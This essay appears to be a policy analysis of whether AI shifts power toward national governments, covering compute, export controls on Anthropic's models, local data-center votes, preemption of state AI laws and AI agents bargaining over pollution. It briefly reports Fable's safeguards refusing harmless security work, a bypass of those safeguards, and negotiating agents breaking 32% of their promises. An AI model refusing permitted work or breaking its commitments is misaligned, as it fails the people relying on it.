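People who expect AI to favor central government can point to both scale and control. AI benefits from more computing power in training, more copies working at once and more data, and a country can draw on far more of each than a town, a canton or even a large state. A Chinese province can withhold AI from a county because the province runs the system, but a government can also exert control over models it doesn't run. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, although the US government runs none of the leading American models.

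### The cost of training

The largest AI data center in November 2026 was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon's chips run Anthropic's models. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars each. A $40 billion site would cost $2 million per resident for a town of 20,000 people, $4,000 per resident for a state of 10 million, and about $117 per resident for the United States.

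A state that raised the money would still have trouble keeping up. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Larger sites make it easier to train more capable models. Even the fastest builders take up to two years to turn empty land into a working data center. At the recent rate, the record grows about elevenfold in two years, so a state that took that long to copy today's largest site would open with less than a tenth of the new leader's capacity.

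Private companies pay for almost all of this, spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centers. BloombergNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* reports that analysts sharply raised their forecasts of that spending between August 2025 and February 2026. A company that has trained a model wants to rent it to as many customers as possible, including towns. So although high training costs keep states from building their own frontier models, those costs help a national government only if it gets better or earlier access than everyone else. Most national governments lack the leverage to demand such access. According to Epoch AI's November newsletter, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

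### The number of agents

Once a model exists, the main limit on its use is the number of chips available to run it. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated that the world's new chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents using today's best models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply, to calculate how many processors manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied by the number of agents each processor can run at once.

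An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 full-time employees. The agents using the best models would therefore match the hours of 140 million to 700 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. AI inference capacity also grew by a factor of 4.6 in one year, while the chips' computing power grew by a factor of 2.6, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

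If the US government ran a million such agents, it would have one for every 342 residents. A town of 20,000 that spent as much per resident could run 58. They would work as many hours as 244 full-time employees, which is probably more than the town's entire office staff. The town would become far more competent than it is today, but in a dispute with the national government it would face about 17,000 times as many agents as it had.

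The extra agents would not help the national government 17,000 times as much. If a lawsuit involved 500,000 pages of evidence and an agent could read 1,000 pages an hour, the town's 58 agents would finish in about nine hours. The government's agents would finish almost at once, but saving those nine hours would make no difference in court.

Having more agents helps more when they are searching for the best of many ideas. Suppose each agent drafts one legal argument, and the drafts' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 points and a standard deviation of 5. The best of 58 drafts would score about 82 on average and the best of a million about 94, a 12-point lead that could decide a close case. The real lead would probably be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas and somebody still has to recognize the best draft.

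### Pooled data

National governments also see far more cases of rare events than local ones do. Suppose carbon monoxide seriously poisons one person in 10,000 each year. In a place that averages n cases a year, the actual count typically differs from n by about √n through chance alone, so the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√n.

| Place | Residents | Expected cases a year | Sampling error of the rate |
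|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 20,000 | 2 | 71% |
| 50 such towns together | 1 million | 100 | 10% |
| State | 10 million | 1,000 | 3% |
| Country | 340 million | 34,000 | 0.5% |

The town would have no cases in about 14% of years, and four or more in another 14%. It could not tell from its own figures whether a rule requiring alarms had halved the risk. The country could, and it could also divide its residents into 1,000 groups by traits such as age and type of housing, with an average of 34 cases per group, compared with one for the state.

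The table also shows that most of the gain in accuracy comes while the dataset is still small. Fifty towns that share their records reduce the error from 71% to 10% without help from the national government. If the national government publishes its figures, a town can use them for free, and the larger dataset makes the town more competent too. Data strengthens the national government relative to the towns mainly when the government keeps it private.

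Pooling can also hide a local cause. Suppose faulty boilers in one housing complex triple a town's risk, giving it six cases in a year instead of two. If the country were divided into 17,000 towns of this size, about 280 would have six or more cases in any year by chance. An official in the capital who sees only the totals cannot tell the dangerous town from the unlucky ones. The town's fire chief, who went to all six calls, knows they came from the same complex.

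If the national records include addresses, AI could also find the cluster, probably sooner than an overworked fire department. It could not find facts that nobody wrote down, such as a caretaker blocking the vents every winter to save heat. To learn such facts, a national agency would have to send someone to look or ask the town.

### Who got the strongest models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Because attackers could misuse it, the company gave it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. It later added more partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. This selection leaves out small governments, but they still benefit indirectly because many partners maintain software that governments use. A town receives the partners'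 fixes when it next updates that software.

Even large governments had to wait for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), describes the model using the company's statements and public reporting. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects military networks, was using Mythos in April. Axios reported that CISA, the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks, including those of states and towns, did not have access.

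President Trump set out a more regular procedure on June 2 in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The procedure covers models that the NSA considers especially capable in cybersecurity. A developer can voluntarily give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out any licensing requirement. Trump also told CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals and local utilities obtain security tools, including these models "where appropriate". States and towns may therefore get early access when federal officials judge it appropriate.

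A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. On June 12, the Commerce Department placed both under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to exclude foreign nationals immediately but could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

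The government had learned that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it did strengthen the safeguard that the researchers had bypassed. Researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong.

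The government restored access in stages. On June 26, it let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, DW reported. They included major corporations and government agencies, according to Semafor reporting cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The approval letter left the restrictions on Fable in place, Fortune (2026) noted. Fable, the version an ordinary city office could use, returned on July 1. The order covered only the two newest models, so a city could use older ones in the meantime and might hardly have noticed the restrictions.

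The controls also affected Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 but, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners. It received approval for a broad launch on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, since any company considering refusal has seen what happened to Anthropic. The center also thinks the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of review by courts or Congress.

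The administration reportedly finished the detailed rules in August but did not publish them. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the rules covered. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. A president could also favor friendly states over hostile ones in this way. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a state would have difficulty finding out if it did. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a partial remedy, which is for officials to keep their security tests classified but publish the criteria for choosing which models to review.

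The federal government has also learned of discoveries before the public did. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models over the previous months. They had told the US government promptly and had since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies withheld their methods but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

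Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two other findings in detail, neither of which affected systems in use. Developers have good reason to withhold a discovery that could do real damage, so a state or canton is least likely to hear early about the discoveries that matter most in a conflict.

### Why published lags understate the center's lead

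Published estimates of the open-weight lag count from the day a closed model reaches the public. If a national government had the model earlier, its lead over a town is

published lag + length of early access

Suppose open-weight models are four months behind the newest public models. If the government uses its full 30 days of early access, a town with its own open-weight model is five months behind the government. The wait for Mythos was longer than 30 days. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April and released Fable, the first public model of its class, on June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). With two months of early access, the town would be six months behind. A town that rents the newest public model has no lag by the published measure, but in this example it would be two months behind the government.

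A town could have the latest public model and still lack some abilities that a selected partner has. Fable's safeguards also block some harmless security work, because Anthropic set them to refuse doubtful requests. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, and it limited the strongest capabilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic offers state and local governments credits to look for weaknesses in their systems, but these pay for its publicly available models (Hoodline, *Claude Cash Blitz*, 2026).

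Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how long the hidden lead is. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to reveal when they made their discoveries in cryptography, and those dates would have shown how long their unreleased models had been that capable. The companies always have the longest lead because they test a model before anyone else sees it.

Early access also does not help an agency that cannot use the model. Defense One (2026) reported that in June, senior federal technology officials wanted to adopt Mythos but were still waiting for White House guidance. A town that adopts a public model on the day of its release may be ahead of a federal department that takes six months to approve it.

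### Where a lead of months matters

A lead of this size hardly matters for routine work such as the drainage ordinance, but it can affect the result of a contest.

Cyber defenders need to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Suppose that on January 1 federal agencies get a model that finds flaws in their systems. A town gets similar help on April 1, and attackers can download an equally capable model on July 1. If repairs take four months, the federal agencies finish two months before attackers can get the model, but the town finishes on August 1 and is exposed for a month.

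In this race, though, the town and the federal government are usually on the same side. When a federal agency finds a flaw in widely used software and gets it repaired, it protects the town too. Trump's June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs, and in September the Center for Internet Security (2026) started a pilot with OpenAI to help state and local governments defend themselves. The federal government's lead makes these governments safer but more dependent. It helps least with software that only one town uses, such as an old control program at its waterworks, because nobody else has a reason to check it.

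A brief lead in AI can become a lasting advantage through negotiation. Suppose a national agency would pay up to $10 million to run a pipeline across a county's land, and the county would accept as little as $4 million. If each side can only guess at the other's limit, they might settle at about $7 million. An agency whose model can estimate the county's limit from years of budgets and meeting minutes might hold out for $5 million. The county may get an equally good model two months later, but by then it will have signed a 30-year contract. It could protect itself by delaying the signature or asking for a clause that allows the price to be renegotiated.

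There is little sign that central governments get early access to new models for litigation. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access so that they can evaluate new models and test safeguards. A government lawyer defending the route of a highway probably uses the same public models as the town's lawyer. If the central government did get each model first, it could keep a small lead throughout a lawsuit, because it would have a newer model by the time the weaker side caught up. But its larger number of AI agents and lawyers may matter more in court than a head start.

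Surveillance depends even less on having the newest model. A ministry that wants to read every payment by every grant recipient can do so with last year's model, as long as it has the records and enough chips. The people it watches cannot offset that advantage by getting a better chatbot. Encryption is the exception, because an agency that learns of a weakness before others could read messages that their senders think are secure. That advantage lasts until the senders change their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and a town that relies on old software and one part-time technician will probably take longer.

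### Limits on the center's control

A national government that relies on private companies for its best AI does not fully control it. The government can deny a model to others much more easily than it can get the most out of the model itself. The Commerce Department could stop people from using Fable, but it could not have built Fable or made Anthropic's engineers improve it. The United States also had trouble acting as a single customer. The NSA used Mythos even though its parent department, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

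Governments elsewhere are in a weaker position. When Anthropic shut off Fable and Mythos on June 12, a Swiss federal ministry using Fable would have lost access at the same moment as a canton using it. American organizations regained access to Mythos first. The strongest models therefore do little to shift power from regional to national governments in countries without a leading developer, and both levels of government have reason to keep an alternative such as Apertus.

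Knowledge also spreads even when its discoverers keep quiet. Two companies found weaknesses in cryptography separately, which suggests that others will too. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The post-quantum standards are also public, so any county can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Still, a county gets only the results that are published, while the organization with the stronger model can go on to find the next one.

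Competition among developers also limits any single company's power. If Anthropic refused to serve a city or raised its prices, the city could turn to OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model. But competition weakens the companies' bargaining power with the national government too. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI signed a contract for classified military systems the day after the administration acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of its own contract.

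American developers also answer to the same government. A user who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI after June 12 found that federal officials had influenced the release of OpenAI's next model too. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Competition protects a state against the federal government mainly if at least one good supplier is beyond Washington's reach, as the Chinese developers of open-weight models largely are.

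The federal government has less legal power over open-weight models, which people can download, than over models that a company rents out. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left federal officials only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A state that runs one may be several months further behind the strongest models than the published figures suggest, but it has a better chance of keeping its model if the federal government objects.

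## Local votes on data centers and national override of state AI laws

Towns, counties and states can have power over AI without running a model themselves, because they control much of the access to the land, electricity, water and permits that the largest AI systems need. A town can, for example, refuse to host a frontier data center.

Many local votes on data centers took place on November 3, 2026, the day of the US midterm elections. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. The industry lost everywhere except in Harwood, North Dakota. Other counts differ a little. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a consulting firm's list of 45 measures, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts 13 states. *Revolting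 Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Few voters seem to have been thinking about the balance between local and national government.

### What a local vote can stop

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven. The examples in the table come from *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

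| Type of measure | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Granville, Urbana and Piqua, Ohio | No new data centers within the city |
| Ban above a certain size | Conneaut, Defiance and Sunbury, Ohio | No data centers that use more than 25 megawatts |
| Voter approval | One community in Wisconsin | Developments over $450 million need a public vote |
| Advisory question | One community in New Jersey | None in law, but officials learn what voters want |
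| Extra review (rejected) | Harwood, North Dakota | Would have slowed large projects without banning them |

A 25-megawatt limit excludes the sites that train frontier models, since the largest one, in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 40 times as much. A server with eight processors needs only about 10 kilowatts, so a city with such a limit can still run its own AI. A complete ban with a careless definition of "data center" could cover the city's own server room.

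These measures apply only inside a community's borders, and a new zoning rule usually cannot stop a project that already has its permits. Local zoning also generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, and many state universities are exempt. Ruddock reports that residents of Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, have been fighting a data center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal research center.

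Harwood, a town of about 940 people, voted on a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105. The measure did not ask voters whether to allow a data center, and it would not have affected the $3 billion site that Applied Digital was already building. The mayor disputes that the vote was a referendum on data centers. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that supporters blame the measure's defeat on the campaign against it.

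The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, told Rogelberg that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. The company says it holds more public meetings than the law requires. AI could help a town this small check a developer's noise and water studies for far less than a consultant would charge. But residents can use it that way only if they get the studies before the council decides, which Harwood's measure tried to guarantee.

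### Moving to a more willing town

A developer rejected by one town can try another. If one suitable town in 41 would accept a data center and each town decided independently, a developer with 100 possible sites would have a 92% chance of finding at least one willing town. The real odds are probably lower, because opposition spreads from town to town and few places can supply enough power for a very large site.

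A developer's alternatives also limit what a town can demand. If a developer expects to earn $300 million at its favorite site and $280 million at the next best, the first town can ask for up to $20 million in payments or protections before the developer leaves. If every other town nearby refuses, and the best remaining site, in another region, would earn the developer only $200 million, the first town can ask for up to $100 million. Refusals therefore make it more profitable for the remaining towns to say yes. Rogelberg reports that AI companies have begun to promise perks and community benefits to win over local governments.

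A town that accepts a data center collects the payments, while its neighbors share the extra demand on the power grid and perhaps on a river. This is a spillover in Oates's sense and a reason to let the state decide. A state can also prevent a developer from moving to the next town. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* notes that New York has started the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers. Maine came close to a statewide ban, but its governor vetoed it, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine both want a pause. Georgia's voters also gave Democrats control of the commission that regulates utilities, after a campaign in which data centers' effect on power bills was a major issue.

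But a state can also force towns to accept data centers, because American local governments get their powers from their states. Some local governments have more protection than others. Ruddock describes ten Ohio cities and villages that wrote their limits into their charters, which a council cannot change unless residents vote again, but Kingsland's council could rescind its data center ordinance by itself.

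A state could also use its control over permits to ask for computing time instead of money, and use that time to improve its own administration. One thousandth of the power used by a site the size of New Carlisle is about one megawatt, enough for roughly 80 servers with eight processors each. That would probably cover the routine office work of most states' local governments. Those governments would become more competent but would depend on the site's owner.

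### Effects on large projects

Local opposition has delayed or blocked many large projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Its count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that cancellations doubled in the third quarter, halting an estimated $64 billion of planned investment.

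Adding these figures together would be misleading because a project that opponents delayed in March and blocked in May could be counted twice. Companies also cancel projects because they lack financing or power, and a delay may last only a few months. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that developers have started to fight back and have won some cases.

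There is little sign that the refusals have slowed AI as a whole, since the largest sites have kept growing quickly. The effect could grow, because state and local governments increasingly adopt restrictions before anyone proposes a project, according to Data Center Watch. But even a slowdown would not clearly strengthen towns relative to the national government. Most towns rent their AI from the same data centers, so a shortage would also raise the prices they pay, and the national government could better afford the increase.

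### How Congress can override state and local laws

A national government can take away such powers through preemption, which means overriding subnational laws with a national one. In the United States, the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Rubenstein explains in *Federalism & Algorithms* that a federal statute can preempt state law expressly, in its text, or by implication, when nobody could obey both laws or when the state law would frustrate the purpose of the federal one.

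Congress could use this power on data center sites. It did something similar for cell towers in 1996, when it left zoning to local governments but forbade them to ban wireless service. A law like that for data centers would void Granville's ban but might still allow rules on noise and distance from homes.

So far, though, the national debate has mostly been about state laws on AI itself. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (section 43201(c)). The provision probably would not have affected zoning, since a rule about where to put a building does not regulate a model. Hung (2026) points out in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the provision set no national rules to replace the state ones and assigned no agency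 to write any.

Many House members who voted for the bill did not know it contained the provision, according to Rubenstein. One of them, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said she would have voted no if she had known. Legal scholars and state attorneys general warned that the provision was probably unconstitutional. Congress can displace state law by regulating companies, but it generally cannot order state legislatures not to legislate.

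Senator Ted Cruz tried to avoid this problem by letting states regulate AI at the risk of losing federal money for broadband. Hung argues that this could have had the same effect as a ban, because all 50 states receive that money. Opponents of the moratorium included 260 state legislators, 40 attorneys general and the Republican Governors Association. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and the one senator who voted to keep it reportedly did so by mistake.

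### Executive action and the bills of 2026

By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to pass a similar measure, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to contest state AI laws, and it withheld part of the federal broadband money from any state whose AI rules were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California had the most at stake because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) notes.

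In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Rubenstein notes that courts have let federal agencies preempt state law through binding regulations, but a policy statement is not binding.

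By then, Colorado had already weakened its law. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had challenged it in court, and the governor signed a milder version on May 14, before any judge had ruled. EPIC objected that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had amended the law before, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Still, the federal government can get some of what it wants by making a state law expensive to defend, even if its legal argument is weak.

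Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower approach in June. Their draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would also have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

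Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, set rules for businesses that use AI and decide what their own agencies buy. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than federal law. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

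None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and Democrats will take control of the House in January. No federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. The executive order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them. State and local governments also still control zoning for data centers. The federal government has been quicker to control the models themselves, for example by restricting Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June.

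### One national rule or fifty state laws

Supporters of a national rule argue that different state laws raise costs, slow innovation and make it harder to compete with China. The burden is heaviest on small companies. If it costs a company $50,000 a year to comply with each state's law, complying with 50 laws costs $2.5 million. That would be a negligible expense for OpenAI but a quarter of revenue for a startup that brings in $10 million a year. AI can reduce this cost by reading and comparing the laws, though it does not help much if two states require products that work differently.

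A state's AI law can also affect people in other states, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If that state were California, its voters would be setting rules for people in Ohio, who cannot vote there. This is a strong argument for a national standard for frontier models, whose risks cross borders, but a much weaker one for overriding a school district's rules on chatbots.

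Rubenstein defends state experiments because differing state laws can satisfy more people's preferences than a single national rule can, and because states can test several approaches at once. For example, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it as premature and asked for further study. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Rubenstein argues that SB 1047 was useful even though it failed, because a real chance of regulation led AI companies to reveal which rules they would accept.

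States experiment less independently than the idea of states as policy laboratories suggests. Rubenstein acknowledges that national interest groups promote the same bills in many states and that policies often divide along party lines. States with more expertise can also supervise AI better, leaving residents of other states less protected. Cheap AI could narrow that gap by helping a small state study a developer's safety plan.

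States can also agree on common rules without Congress. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Federalism doesn’t end with artificial intelligence* cites the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business transactions that states adopted voluntarily. Rubenstein mentions a working group on AI policy with more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. Such agreements are slow to reach, and a single large state can stay out.

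Hung favors letting Congress set a minimum that states may exceed. If federal law required companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, a state could require reports within five days but could not allow 30. Companies would still face different rules in different states, but every state's rule would be at least as strict as the federal one. Courts would also have to decide what counts as stricter, because a state law with a five-day deadline that covers only half as many companies could be more or less protective than the federal law.

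### Legal authority that AI cannot replace

AI can help a state write a law that survives a legal challenge. A model can compare the draft with federal statutes, find cases in which similar laws failed, and prepare replies to the Justice Department's arguments. This helps most when Congress has not been clear, because judges then have to decide how much tension between state and federal law is acceptable. If Congress expressly forbids a type of state law and has the constitutional power to do so, good legal arguments are unlikely to save the law, even in a state with hundreds of lawyers, such as California.

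The federal government can also use AI in this contest. Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. A small federal team could not read them all closely, but with AI it could check each new bill for conflicts with federal law. States would then find it harder to pass laws without federal officials noticing.

Competence helps a state somewhat more against conditions on federal money, because a state that uses AI to run its services more cheaply can better afford to give up a grant. But AI cannot lay broadband cable, so refusing a broadband grant would still leave some residents without a connection.

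In 2025, the states kept their authority mainly because their legislators, attorneys general and governors persuaded senators of both parties, and they would have had much the same influence without AI. How much political support regional governments need to keep their powers depends on the constitution. In the United States, Congress can override many state laws with an ordinary statute. In Switzerland, moving a power from the cantons to the federal government generally requires a constitutional amendment, which must win a majority of voters nationwide and in more than half of the cantons.

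## A proposal for AI agents to bargain between communities

Spillovers are a common reason for national governments to override local laws. Two towns can sometimes settle a spillover themselves, as the riverside and hill towns could with their drains. But if 200 towns and a dozen factories share a river, finding everyone involved, agreeing on terms and checking compliance may cost more than the agreement is worth. People then leave the river to a central government, even if that government could not run anything more cheaply. AI agents might lower the cost of such agreements enough for communities to manage the river themselves.

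### Coase's argument for bargaining

The economist Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that harm between neighbors runs in both directions. A factory's smoke hurts the people nearby, but stopping the smoke hurts the factory's owner, so the question is which harm is worse.

In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and adding a third steer raises the yearly crop damage from $3 to $6. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs an extra $3. If it does not, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the steer gone, and a rancher who keeps it gives up that money. In both cases, the rancher keeps the steer only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs, so the law determines who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

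This result, now known as the Coase theorem, requires clear initial rights and costless bargaining. Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic, because people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that it is followed. When smoke affects a vast number of people, he thought government regulation might well work better, though a general rule will also apply in places where it makes no sense.

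Bargaining is easier when one organization can act for many people. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) cites research on Denmark, where farmers hold the rights and waterworks can pay them to pollute less. A waterworks can negotiate on behalf of all its customers.

### Agents that negotiate for people

Seb Krier proposes in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents take over this work. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay, which the Cosmos Institute published, in a personal capacity.

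Each person would have an agent that learns what he or she wants, down to details such as tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays. The agent would negotiate with other agents. For example, if a child on the street has asthma, the family's agent could charge diesel trucks a high price to drive through. A delivery company's agent would either pay or choose another route. If a neighbor in labor needed to get to the hospital, the agents would drop the price to zero.

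Agents could also form groups. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents responding to a factory's plans with a single price for accepting more pollution. Once the parties agree, software would monitor the result and, when the conditions are met, release money from escrow, an account that neither side controls.

The state would still define property rights, run the courts and enforce criminal law. It would also forbid actions whose harm nobody can reasonably put a price on, such as making a dangerous pathogen. Krier describes this as a change from "central planner" to "framework guarantor".

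Most of the essay is about individuals and companies, but it suggests that agents could also represent whole neighborhoods or cities. If households' agents deal directly with a factory, the town council and the national government both lose part of their jobs. But a council whose town has its own agent can settle matters that it used to leave to the national government.

### Two towns and a polluting plant

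Suppose a plant on the border between Milltown and Lakeside emits four tons of soot a day. Each of those tons does $100,000 of damage a year in Milltown and $150,000 in Lakeside. The plant can eliminate the first ton for $100,000 a year, but each further ton costs more to eliminate.

| Tons cut | Plant's yearly cost | Damage avoided in both towns | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
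| 1 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 | $700,000 | $750,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | $1,500,000 | $1,000,000 | −$500,000 |

With no rule and no deal, the plant cuts nothing. Suppose a national rule requires all such plants to cut three tons, because most of them are in crowded suburbs where each ton does $500,000 of damage. In Milltown and Lakeside, the third ton costs $400,000 to remove but does $250,000 of damage, which lowers the rule's net benefit there to $50,000.

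The towns could instead pay the plant $400,000 a year to cut two tons. The plant and the towns would each gain $100,000, for a net benefit of $200,000 before bargaining costs. The deal is better than no rule if bargaining costs less than $200,000 a year, and better than the national rule if bargaining costs less than $150,000. The national rule is therefore better if lawyers and pollution studies cost $180,000, but the deal is better if AI agents do the same work for $20,000. A well-informed national government could still match the deal by ordering this plant to cut two tons.

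Cheap agents would make a bigger difference if households had to bargain for themselves. If the damage falls on 5,000 households, cutting two tons is worth $100 a year to each, which is less than many lawyers charge for an hour. An agent that charged a dollar would make bargaining worthwhile. Towns already solve much of this problem, because a council can negotiate for all its residents and the plant then deals with two parties instead of 5,000.

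*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives economic reasons to expect bargaining costs to fall. Agents can learn prices, negotiate and monitor compliance at very low cost, and they can conduct many negotiations at once without getting tired. But easy communication can also cause congestion. Employers already receive floods of AI-written job applications, and a plant could likewise receive thousands of AI-written claims for damages. Shahidi and colleagues consider the overall effect on welfare an open empirical question.

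### What researchers have tested

AI agents can already make simple deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without checking with their owners. Participants generally rated the deals as fair, though one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. These were friendly trades between colleagues who could ignore any offer they disliked, whereas Lakeside would still have the soot if it rejected a deal.

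Agents have more trouble keeping promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board of colored squares. Each agent often needed the other to pay for a move, so they promised to cover each other's costs. Averaged across six models, agents failed to keep 32% of these promises, from 1% for the most reliable model to 94% for the least.

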